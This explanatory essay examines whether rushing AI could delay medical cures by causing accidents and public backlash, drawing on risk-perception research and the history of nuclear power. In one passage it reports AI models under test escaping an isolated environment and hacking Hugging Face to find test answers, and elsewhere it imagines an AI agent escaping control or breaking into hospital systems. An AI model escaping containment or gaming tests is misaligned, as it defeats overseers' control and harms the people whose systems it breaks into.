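# Could Reckless AI Development Delay Its Own Benefits? Accidents, Public Backlash and the Historical Record

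## The argument that rushing AI could delay its medical benefits

Many people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up medical research, and some of them oppose slowing AI down because patients who die during a slowdown would miss the cures. One reply is that AI would bring these cures, but rushing its development could delay them. On this view, hasty development makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would lead to a backlash, meaning a hostile response by the public, courts, customers or lawmakers that slows or stops a technology after harm or the fear of harm. The backlash would then delay the cures for longer than careful development would have. The dispute is partly about history, since several older technologies also went through accidents and backlashes.

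### The promise and the objection

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he forecasts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines such a system doing a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out.

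Amodei claims that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that together they drive more than half of the progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. Perhaps most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue many at once. He therefore guesses at a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery, but doubts a hundredfold one because cells and animals take time to grow and researchers need several tries to get things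 right.

If Amodei is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method behind the list. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he expected AI as capable as humans within two years. If the compressed century of medicine starts by then, it would end by 2038 on his forecast.

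On this view, a year of delay could mean many more deaths. Fortune (2023) quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as saying, "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives." *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that more than 60 million additional people might be alive to benefit if the cures came a year sooner, though it calls the whole scenario "a big assumption".

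Sixty million is roughly the number of people who die each year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The figure is better read as an upper limit, because it includes deaths that no medicine could prevent and assumes that cures reach everyone at once. Amodei thinks that perhaps half of the health benefits might reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Even a tenth of the upper limit would be 6 million deaths for each year of delay.

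In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) defends faster development mainly for the sake of the billions of people now alive, rather than for technology's own sake, and he counts faster medical progress among the main benefits. He gives less weight to effects in the very distant future because nobody can predict them confidently.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has turned a similar thought into a model. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation: surgery may kill the patient at once, but waiting has its own risk, which accumulates. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Suppose also that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise this to about 1,400 years by holding everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.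 If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everybody immediately, the launch raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. Much of the work here comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same inequality would give a threshold of about 33%.

Bostrom still supports caution in some cases. When he allows safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best delay is often months or a few years, and for many settings he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He counts only the interests of existing people, and he warns that the model does not by itself imply a policy.

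### The reply

A launch in Bostrom's simplest model has two possible results: it succeeds, or everyone dies. The model has no branch in which an AI accident kills some thousands of people, governments shut much of the field down, and the cures arrive decades late. The reply is about that missing branch, and it consists of four claims:

1. Haste makes a serious AI accident more likely.
2. A serious accident provokes a backlash.
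3. The backlash restricts AI broadly, medical uses included.
4. The resulting delay is longer than the one that caution would have caused.

Janet Egan and Cole Salvador make this argument in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, a commentary published by Just Security in March 2025. They compare AI to nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expansion. Egan and Salvador fear that one large AI disaster, in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology, would destroy public trust in the same way and lead to a wave of restrictive regulation. The consequences they list include delays to drug discovery, slower economic growth and a chance for China to overtake the United States. Others cite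 different disasters. Futurism quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge on the Hindenburg, the airship whose destruction ended interest in airships.

One of the four claims, that haste causes accidents, seems plausible for AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models under test had escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan (2026), in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*, report that the damage was limited. They add that the race between companies could discourage investment in alignment, the slow scientific work of making AI systems act as people intend. The incident alone does not show that a slower company would have avoided it.

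Slowing down does not necessarily make AI development safer. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could make matters worse. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into the military, or computing hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. The argument that rushing could delay AI's benefits therefore supports specific precautions that take time, such as testing and better security, more convincingly than it supports delay in general.

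Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) cites a survey in which 72% of US adults had concerns about AI, and argues that distrust slows the adoption of new technologies and increases demands for oversight. But when Brookings published the piece, Congress was considering a bill to override state AI rules for ten years, so widespread worry can coexist with a push for deregulation. For the worry to become a backlash, an accident would have to turn it into votes and laws. Some campaigners are preparing for that moment. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) calls for legislation "on the shelf", ready to pass as soon as a disaster makes it politically possible.

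Egan and Salvador give the least support for the step from a general backlash to delays in medicine. They state that a stalled AI industry would delay drug discovery but do not say how. If the accident were a cyberattack, it is not obvious why lawmakers would restrict a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A reader commenting on *The costs of caution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point against the original objection. If the danger comes from large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and medical AI is something different, the reader argues, then caution about language models need not delay medicine.

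If medical AI can be separated from the riskiest systems, neither a well-aimed slowdown nor a well-aimed backlash would harm patients much. If cures depend on the same general-purpose models that write code and run cyberattacks, as they would in Amodei's picture, then limits on those models delay medicine regardless of who imposes them or why. The argument that rushing could delay medical benefits therefore depends on limits being better designed before an accident than after one. Lawmakers who act before an accident have time to write exemptions for medical research, while those acting in the weeks after one may not bother. This is a reasonable guess about politics that can be checked against the historical record.

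Amodei, who was not writing about accidents, notes that medicines generally get used once they exist, and that individuals mostly adopt new health and consumer technologies in the end. He adds that the technologies society has really held back, such as nuclear power, tend to be subject to collective political decisions. A cancer drug designed by an AI system would presumably be adopted as other medicines are, but training the system and building the data centres that run it might well be subject to the kind of political decisions that held back nuclear power.

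Egan and Salvador write that accidents stalled nuclear energy "for generations", but they do not estimate how long an AI backlash would last. If it lasted several decades, the pauses of months or years in many of Bostrom's scenarios would be short by comparison. A proper comparison also has to include probabilities, because a deliberate pause is certain to take time, while a backlash might never happen. The effect on patients also depends on where the backlash occurs. If Americans turned against AI and Chinese laboratories went on to find the cures, the United States would lose its lead, but patients might not lose much.

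Egan and Salvador recommend only modest caution. They do not ask anyone to stop training AI models, and they warn against heavy-handed rules based on speculative fears. They want the US government to keep its technical experts, test the most advanced models, collect reports of AI incidents in one place and agree on emergency plans with industry. These measures might delay medical research very little, in which case even a fairly small chance of a long backlash would justify them. A ten-year halt to AI development would need a stronger justification, because it would delay that research much more.

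### Recoverable accidents and extinction

A different and better-known argument for caution is that advanced AI could kill everyone. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this argument to answer the objection that delay would hold up cures. It says that delaying superintelligence would cost lives if not for the fact that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". It adds that the sick have a better chance if humanity holds off, and that biomedical research can continue in the meantime.

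This answer works only for readers who think extinction fairly likely. The backlash argument concerns accidents after which development can resume, such as a cyberattack that disabled hospitals for a month, or an engineered disease that killed a great many people but left governments and laboratories functioning. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero can still accept every step of the backlash argument. So can someone who shares Barnett's priorities, because a backlash would harm the living patients he wants to help, and the argument doesn't depend on any forecast about the distant future.

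The two arguments can lead to opposite views of the same event. Scanlon and Egan call the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" and consider the world lucky to have had it, since governments can still act while the harm is small. Someone mainly worried about extinction might even welcome heavy restrictions after a limited accident, whereas someone waiting for a cure would fear exactly those restrictions. Bostrom lists, among the dangers of a deliberate pause, that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban in practice. Defenders of the backlash argument fear much the same outcome, but they disagree with him about whether a deliberate pause or the reaction to an accident is more likely to cause it.

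### Four questions for the historical cases

We can use past accidents to test the backlash argument only if we know, for each one, how long the delay lasted, how much of it the accident caused, what people lost, and what the restrictions achieved.

The length of a delay is hard to establish because it depends on a judgement about when a benefit would have reached people without the accident. In their Just Security commentary, Egan and Salvador cite a statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. They also report that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster than before it. These figures measure how far construction fell, but not when the missing reactors would have been running.

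They also don't establish the cause. A decline that follows an accident may have begun earlier, or may be due more to cost, weak demand or a cheaper rival than to public fear. If reactor orders were already falling in 1978, part of the 72% had another cause. This matters a great deal for AI, because a developer's care can prevent an accident but not a decline that would have happened anyway because the technology disappointed investors.

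The harm from a delay depends on what alternatives people have. A ten-year wait for the only treatment for a fatal disease does far more harm than a ten-year wait for a slightly better version of an existing product. That harm has to be weighed against the benefits of restriction, since rules adopted after an accident may prevent further deaths and keep customers willing to use the technology. Rules are a regulatory overreaction only when the benefits lost because of them outweigh the harm they prevent, and in most cases people still disagree about whether they did.

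The choice of cases can also bias the answer. People often cite Chernobyl and the Hindenburg because a technology stalled or ended afterwards, whereas a disaster that an industry survived makes a poor warning. A fair comparison therefore needs to include not only nuclear power but also gene therapy, thalidomide, vaccines, modified crops, medical AI, the AI incidents of 2026, and the Comet, an early jet airliner whose crashes did not permanently keep passengers off jets.

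## Why some accidents provoke a reaction far larger than their death toll

An accident's death toll is a poor guide to the reaction that follows. Probably nobody died from the radiation that escaped at Three Mile Island, yet *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) counts it among the accidents in American history that did the most damage to society as a whole. By contrast, few people stay away from hospitals because of preventable medical errors, which kill between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in the United States, according to an estimate cited in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006).

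The backlash argument is incomplete without an explanation of why some accidents provoke a reaction far larger than their death toll. Its second claim, that a serious AI accident would provoke a backlash, is partly a prediction about what frightens people.

### What people count as risky

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, whose article *Perception of risk* (1987) drew on a decade of questionnaires. He and his colleagues asked people how risky they considered hazards such as nuclear power, handguns and bicycles. The participants also rated each hazard on other qualities, including whether people choose to expose themselves to it, whether they can control it, and how well scientists understand it.

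Many of these qualities overlapped, so that hazards people thought uncontrollable, for instance, also tended to seem catastrophic to them. Slovic's team used factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces a group of overlapping ratings with a single underlying score, and found that two scores captured most of the pattern. The first is dread, which is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both, handguns mainly on dread, and microwave ovens mainly on unfamiliarity. Dread mattered more for politics, because the higher a hazard's dread score, the more strongly people wanted strict regulation of it.

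Slovic also compared the public with professional risk assessors. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, and the league's members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings roughly followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. The public's rankings did not, and mistaken beliefs about death tolls don't fully explain why. When asked how many people nuclear power kills in an ordinary year, the public gave a very low figure, but they still ranked it as the riskiest because they were worried about a year with a serious accident.

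An accident can matter for what it seems to foretell, which Slovic called its signal value. Kasperson's team contrast a train wreck that kills many passengers with a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. The wreck happens in a familiar system, so it causes little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends. The small accident can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody controls the technology and that worse will follow. Some events have the same effect without hurting anyone. If scientists quarrel over a study, the public may conclude that the experts do not understand the hazard. If an official resigns on grounds of conscience, the public may conclude that the managers are hiding something.

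If a patient died because an AI system misread her scan, the death might look like a familiar medical error. People might be far more alarmed if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers for reasons its developers could not explain, even if every patient survived. Such a break-in would be new, hard to understand and apparently out of control, and the patients would never have agreed to the risk.

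But AI poses many different hazards, and a translation app is presumably far from an autonomous weapon on Slovic's two scales. General opinion polls do not show where people would place either. The worried majority in the survey that Brookings cites could be thinking of their jobs or their privacy, which have little to do with dread. Researchers would learn more by asking about control, catastrophe and familiarity separately for each use of AI. If people dreaded autonomous agents but not diagnostic software, lawmakers could more easily restrict the agents without also restricting the software.

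The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that the strong results of Slovic's approach come largely from averages. Dread and unfamiliarity predict perceived risk very well when researchers average everyone's ratings of each hazard and then compare the hazards, because averaging hides the disagreements between people. When Sjöberg looked at individuals instead, the factors explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in how risky people thought a hazard was. He also thought the usual list of qualities left out an important one, the feeling that a technology tampers with nature.

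Average ratings may be the right measure for predicting a national backlash, since a government responds more to the public as a whole than to any one voter. Still, small groups of very committed people often decide whether a law passes, and average ratings do not identify them. The questionnaires also measured what people said they wanted without testing whether legislatures provided it.

Scholars also disagree about whether the public is making a mistake. Slovic thought that lay people often lack information but have a richer idea of risk than experts do. A death count leaves out whether the victims consented, whether the people who bear the risk get any of the benefit, and whether a bad year could kill a hundred thousand people. In *The Laws of Fear*, a review essay on Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concludes instead that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk.

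An accident that does little damage can still justify a strong reaction if it is evidence of a larger danger. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developers' control and causes minor damage, and the developers plan to release a much more capable version within months. A strong reaction is harder to defend when engineers have found and fixed the cause of the accident. Comparing the size of the response with the number of deaths is therefore not enough to identify a regulatory overreaction.

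### How alarm spreads

Alarm can spread from a few witnesses to a legislature, and questionnaire ratings don't explain how. Kasperson and his co-authors compare the process to a signal passing through a series of amplifiers. Scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and groups of friends each select and interpret information about an event, then pass on a changed version. A message can gain force from repetition, open disagreement among experts, dramatic presentation or the images that come with it, such as a mushroom cloud. People then act on what they have heard by refusing to buy the product, suing its maker or demanding new rules, and other people react to those actions.

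The effects can reach firms that did nothing wrong. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, whoever had made it. The same article suggests that Three Mile Island may have increased public worry about the unrelated fields of chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

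If alarm spreads like this, an accident at a reckless AI company could hurt a careful competitor, and an accident in cybersecurity could hurt a medical laboratory. But the point about genetic engineering is only a suggestion, and while buyers could not easily tell a safe Vacherin from a contaminated one, it may be easier to tell a hospital's scan-reading program from an agent that hacks computers.

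Social processes can also weaken the reaction to a risk, which the theory calls attenuation. Kasperson's team mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious, well-documented hazards that aroused surprisingly little public interest at the time. Covering both strong and weak reactions makes the theory flexible, but it also means the theory can describe nearly any outcome after the event. Its originators called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks cause a controversy. More than two decades later, *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) applied it to exposures that experts consider fairly minor.

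Experiments support part of the account. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe one in which Moussaïd and colleagues followed a message on a controversial topic along a chain of people and found that the risk it described grew as people passed it on.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, offer a more specific mechanism, which they call an availability cascade. It starts with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A well-publicised accident provides an easily recalled example, and some people say that the technology is dangerous. Others, who know little about it, reasonably take this as information and adopt the same view, which makes the belief look better supported. Meanwhile, some people who privately disagree keep quiet or pretend to agree to avoid disapproval. As doubts disappear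 from public discussion, the danger seems more obvious. The group can end up believing something false even if everyone in it is rational.

Some people try to start cascades on purpose. Environmental groups publicise apparent disasters to win tighter regulation, and corporations publicise enormous damages awards to win limits on lawsuits. The campaigners who want AI legislation ready "on the shelf" before a disaster are preparing to use the same opportunity. AI companies could try to prevent a cascade, for example by presenting an accident as the work of criminals who misused a sound product. Kuran and Sunstein do not think such campaigns are always bad, since they often draw attention to neglected problems. They propose protecting civil servants from sudden public pressure and requiring cost-benefit analysis and scientific review before new rules take effect.

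Kuran and Sunstein hold that there are facts about how dangerous something is, and that a cascade can move public belief away from them. Kasperson's group deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, because they count the social response as part of the harm. Calling a rule a regulatory overreaction requires something closer to Kuran and Sunstein's view, because the charge depends on an estimate of the real danger. But the Kasperson group's view is a useful warning that a company will badly underestimate an accident's possible consequences if it counts only the likely deaths.

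### Driving after September 11

Fear can kill people if it drives them from a safe technology to a more dangerous one. Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, looked for this effect after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. He hypothesized that some Americans died in road accidents because they drove to avoid flying. He uses "dread risk" a little more narrowly than Slovic, to mean an unlikely event that kills many people at once.

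Passenger miles on US airlines were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. No one recorded how many of the people who stopped flying drove instead, so Gigerenzer relied on official estimates of road traffic. Driving grew most on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic, and the growth ended after about a year.

| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Rural interstates |
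|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

He then estimated how many fatal crashes the country would have had without the attacks. As a baseline he took the average for each month from 1996 to 2000, and added nine because the early months of 2001 had run slightly above that average. Over the 12 months from October 2001, actual fatal crashes exceeded the baseline by 1,505. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives

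1,505 × 1.06 ≈ 1,595 extra deaths,

or about six times the 256 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

Gigerenzer warns that the study cannot exclude every other explanation. New security checks made flying slower and more unpleasant, so some travellers may have driven to avoid the inconvenience rather than out of fear. Deaths per mile driven also rose in the last months of 2001, so stress may have made people drive worse, whether or not they would otherwise have flown. Estimates for the first three months alone range from 353 to 1,018 extra deaths, depending on the baseline used.

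*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* questions the use of national totals in his earlier three-month study. The ecological fallacy means drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. National figures can show that flying fell while road deaths rose, but they can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. The timing and the pattern on rural highways make some effect of this kind likely, but the figure of 1,595 is much less certain.

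Other countries reacted differently. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid's commuter trains in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. After the London bombings of July 2005, fewer people used the Underground, and *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) connects the attacks with harm to cyclists. Secondary deaths seem to depend on what frightened people do instead of taking the train.

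The extra driving also stopped after a year. Grady and Castro claim in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for a technology think tank, that fear of a new technology generally rises, peaks and then declines as people get used to it and find it useful. In 1942, for example, the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings, partly out of fear that records would destroy live music. A poll found that 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union, which later gave up the ban in return for royalties.

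The main examples of fears that faded involve books, recorded music and films, none of which caused a disaster like Chernobyl. They show that people can get over a fear of novelty, but they are weak evidence about fear after a real accident. Laws can also outlast the fear that produced them. Americans returned to their usual driving habits within about a year of the September 11 attacks, but they still queue for the airport security checks introduced in response. An AI scare that lasted a year would delay medical progress very little unless it left behind rules or agencies that kept slowing research.

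### Why COVID-19 did not shut down virus research

Even a very large disaster does not always lead to severe restrictions. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but for years governments did little to limit gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a virus more transmissible or more dangerous. Some people conclude that an AI disaster would also change little.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on LessWrong, replies that pandemics are a bad comparison. Most people regard a pandemic as a natural event, so there is no industry to punish. Three Mile Island had an obvious culprit, and so would a disaster caused by a large technology company. Its author thinks AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame millions of deaths on one company's AI laboratory.

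Several readers of the post were less sure. One noted that COVID-19 may well have come from a laboratory, and argued that the reaction depends on whether everybody quickly learns who caused a disaster. He imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI system that hacked the controls and others blaming terrorists or poor security. A year later the case against the AI is fairly convincing, but the explosion is no longer news. Another reader accepted that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation but doubted that a small one would, and thought small ones were more likely.

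The history of virus research gives some support to the idea that blame matters. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments after a series of safety lapses at its own laboratories. The lapses killed nobody, but the laboratories were clearly responsible, and the pause lasted three years. After COVID-19, whose origin remained in dispute, the government took no comparable step until May 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. By then many American politicians blamed a laboratory in Wuhan. Two episodes cannot prove the point, and a change of president had a lot to do with the second pause.

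Cost may matter as well. Another reader of the post observed that governments must spend public money to prepare for pandemics, whereas nuclear rules mostly limited future growth, a loss that is much harder to see. Restrictions on AI would also cause losses that are hard to see. If they delayed a cancer drug by five years, the patients who died in the meantime would probably never know the drug could have existed, so they would be unlikely to campaign for it.

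Restrictions may also fall on those least able to resist them. One reader pointed out that civilian nuclear power was heavily regulated while military programmes largely were not, and suggested that an AI accident might lead to a ban on ordinary people buying advanced chips while the big laboratories carried on. Such rules could hurt a small company using AI to look for drugs more than the developer that caused the accident.

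## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear power is the usual example of a useful technology that accidents held back, and people who warn that AI could have a "Chernobyl moment" rely on it. The example supports their warning only if the accidents caused much of nuclear power's decline. In the United States, orders for new reactors had nearly stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island.

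### The two accidents

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and partly melted. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* blames mechanical failure and human error. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor's containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete, kept in most of the radioactive material, which is largely why the accident probably killed nobody.

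The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had no comparable shell. On 26 April 1986 serious design flaws and negligence by the operators led to explosions that tore the building open. The exposed core burned and released radioactive material for about nine days. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) reports that by mid-2005 scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to the radiation, almost all among rescue workers, and thought that up to 4,000 people could eventually die of it. Estimates that also count very small doses across the rest of Europe are higher.

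### American orders before and after 1979

Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, point out that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. They had made the case at greater length in a blog post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause …?* The last order came in 1978, they write, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The reactors the US never built therefore include many that utilities had already given up on, or never ordered, before the accident.

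| | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|
| New reactors | Very few orders by the late 1970s, the last in 1978 | No construction starts until 2009 |
| Share of cancellations, 1960–2010 | About 40% | About 60% |
| Construction time | 40 to 60 months for plants finished in the 1960s | Often 150 to 200 months for plants already under construction in 1979 |
| Construction cost per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars | About $1,000 in the 1960s | Up to nearly $11,000 |

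The time and cost figures from Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* are weaker evidence that the accident ruined the industry than they appear, because they compare the 1960s with the 1980s and leave out the years in between, when the industry's problems began. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, studied seven countries and found that costs stopped falling and began to rise rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American licensing records, dates a sharp increase in regulatory and political scrutiny to about 1970. Plants waited longer for an operating licence where state governments were more involved in licensing.

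Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the fall in reactor orders. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, American demand grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years, and utilities ordered plants to match. After the oil crises of the 1970s, growth dropped to around 3%. Utilities normally aim to have 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but they had 35% more in 1975 and still had at least 30% more in 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order a reactor, even if the public thought it was safe.

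High interest rates made things worse. They peaked at around 20% in about 1980, and a reactor earns nothing until it is finished, so its owner's debt builds up throughout construction. Even at 10%, a dollar borrowed at the start grows to $1.61 of debt after five years and $4.18 after fifteen.

The Three Mile Island accident mainly affected plants that were already under construction. These made up about a third of the US fleet, according to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, issued many new safety requirements after 1979, and builders had to alter half-complete plants. Each extra year was very expensive at the interest rates of the time, so it makes little sense to treat regulation and borrowing costs as separate causes of the added expense.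 Some utilities also slowed construction because they no longer needed the electricity. Long delays were not inevitable, however, as the owner of the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, also under construction in 1979, finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt.

Koomey and Hultman conclude that the other causes together affected new orders more than the accident did, but *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* claims that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet, which the country had once hoped to expand to 1,000 plants by 2000. The dates support Koomey and Hultman on why orders stopped, since an accident in 1979 cannot explain cancellations in 1975. They are less decisive about why orders never came back. Interest rates fell during the 1980s, but by then every utility had seen its neighbours struggle with enormous bills, some of them due to the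 accident. Three Mile Island may well have turned a slump into a much longer halt. The slump probably also explains a good deal of the 72% fall in construction that Egan and Salvador link to the accident.

### Why reactors became so expensive

If regulators had caused most of the increase in cost, the backlash argument would be much stronger. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined what American builders spent on 107 plants. Manufacturers usually expect a product to get cheaper as they make more of it, but the plants' costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even when builders repeated a design, and for three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

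For one typical design, the team divided the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 among 61 kinds of expense. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, accounted for 72% of it. In 1988, the federal database behind these figures listed several reasons: new regulations had appeared rapidly, engineers kept changing designs to meet them, crews had to redo finished work, managers were preoccupied with inspections, and morale was low.

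Some of this is clearly connected to Three Mile Island. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour dropped abruptly between 1979 and 1980. But poor management also mattered. A survey found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, work areas were overcrowded, or crews' schedules clashed.

Eash-Gates and her colleagues also studied the containment building in more detail and attributed roughly 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering directly with the work. The share for all safety regulation could be higher, because safety was also one reason for redesigning the building and may have contributed to the low morale. The figure also covers only one part of the plant, and it spans four decades rather than the years just after the accident. Still,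 it is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulation alone made nuclear power unaffordable.

Koomey and Hultman blame haste for part of the problem. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the industry rushed to build new plants before it had learned enough from earlier ones. Many projects began construction with as little as 10% of the design complete. Reckless development can thus delay a technology's benefits even without an accident or backlash, because companies that build too early can end up with a product nobody wants to buy.

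### Did Chernobyl stop the rest of the world?

Chernobyl was a far worse accident, and it alarmed people in many countries. In Finland, the share of people who viewed nuclear energy positively fell from 35% to 22%. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), tries to estimate how many reactors the world lost because of the accident.

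They took the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and compared the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after 1986. On average a country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl. The fall was about 0.7 a year in the 15 democracies, while the simplest version of the analysis found no clear change in the other 19 countries. Over 38 years this adds up to

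0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors.

This estimate is weak because it counts reactors when they start operating. A reactor that opened in 1987 was probably ordered in the 1970s, so a sudden fall in openings just after Chernobyl mostly reflects decisions utilities made years earlier. Makarin's team note that the American fleet grew steeply even after Three Mile Island and stopped growing only after Chernobyl. But the NRC granted no construction permits for decades after 1979, so the fleet was bound to stop growing once utilities finished the plants they had already started. The draft extends the earlier trend and so attributes 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl. Most of these would probably not have been built even without Chernobyl, because American utilities were placing so few orders by 1978.

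The method also cannot separate the effect of Chernobyl from that of other changes at about the same time, such as the collapse in oil prices in 1986, which made alternatives to nuclear power cheaper. The accident surely stopped some reactors from being built, particularly in countries whose governments turned against nuclear power soon afterwards, but 389 is much too many to attribute to it with any confidence.

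The draft's evidence on politics is more convincing. Members of Congress who received money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and the companies increased their donations. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving many more speeches against nuclear energy in 1987, but did not speak more about health or clean air in general. American newspapers that already carried more fossil fuel advertising published more articles against nuclear power in the months after the accident. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may give to politicians who already agree with them. But it suggests that an accident is more dangerous to a technology with powerful competitors, because they can keep using the accident against it after the public has lost interest.

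The public calmed down somewhat after Chernobyl. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that support for nuclear power fell further in the parts of Sweden that received the most fallout, but that the gap with the rest of the country had started to shrink by the late 1980s. This is limited evidence of how opinion changed in Sweden as a whole, because people everywhere had heard about the accident.

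### France kept building

The French public saw the same news from Pennsylvania and Ukraine, yet France kept opening reactors. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government had decided to replace imported oil with nuclear power, and a single state-owned utility ordered reactors of similar design in large batches. France had 43 reactors in operation by 1985, more than any country except the United States, and added more than a dozen after Chernobyl.

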